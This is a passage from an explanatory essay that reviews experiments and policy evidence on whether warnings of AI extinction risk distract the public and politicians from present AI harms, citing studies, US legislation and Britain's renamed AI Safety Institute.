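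Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how serious they would be.

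Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second study, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third study found no such effect.

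The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both present harms and extinction, but they measured ratings within minutes of reading. Someone can give deepfakes and extinction eight out of ten each, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research money and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

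The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms holds in politics only if the warnings have led politicians to concentrate on future dangers and give present problems less attention than they otherwise would. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that there is little evidence for this, since concern about present harms has held steady or grown alongside the warnings. Attention to those harms might have grown faster without the warnings, but nobody has shown that it would have.

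Congress's record does not fit the objection well. The Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, won one vote 409 to 2 and became law, while none of the frontier bills has reached the floor.

The objection has better support in Britain. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Some of the institute's staff and money might otherwise have gone to studying bias. But ministers had created the institute because of frontier risk, so they probably would not have spent the same money on bias if nobody had warned them about extinction.
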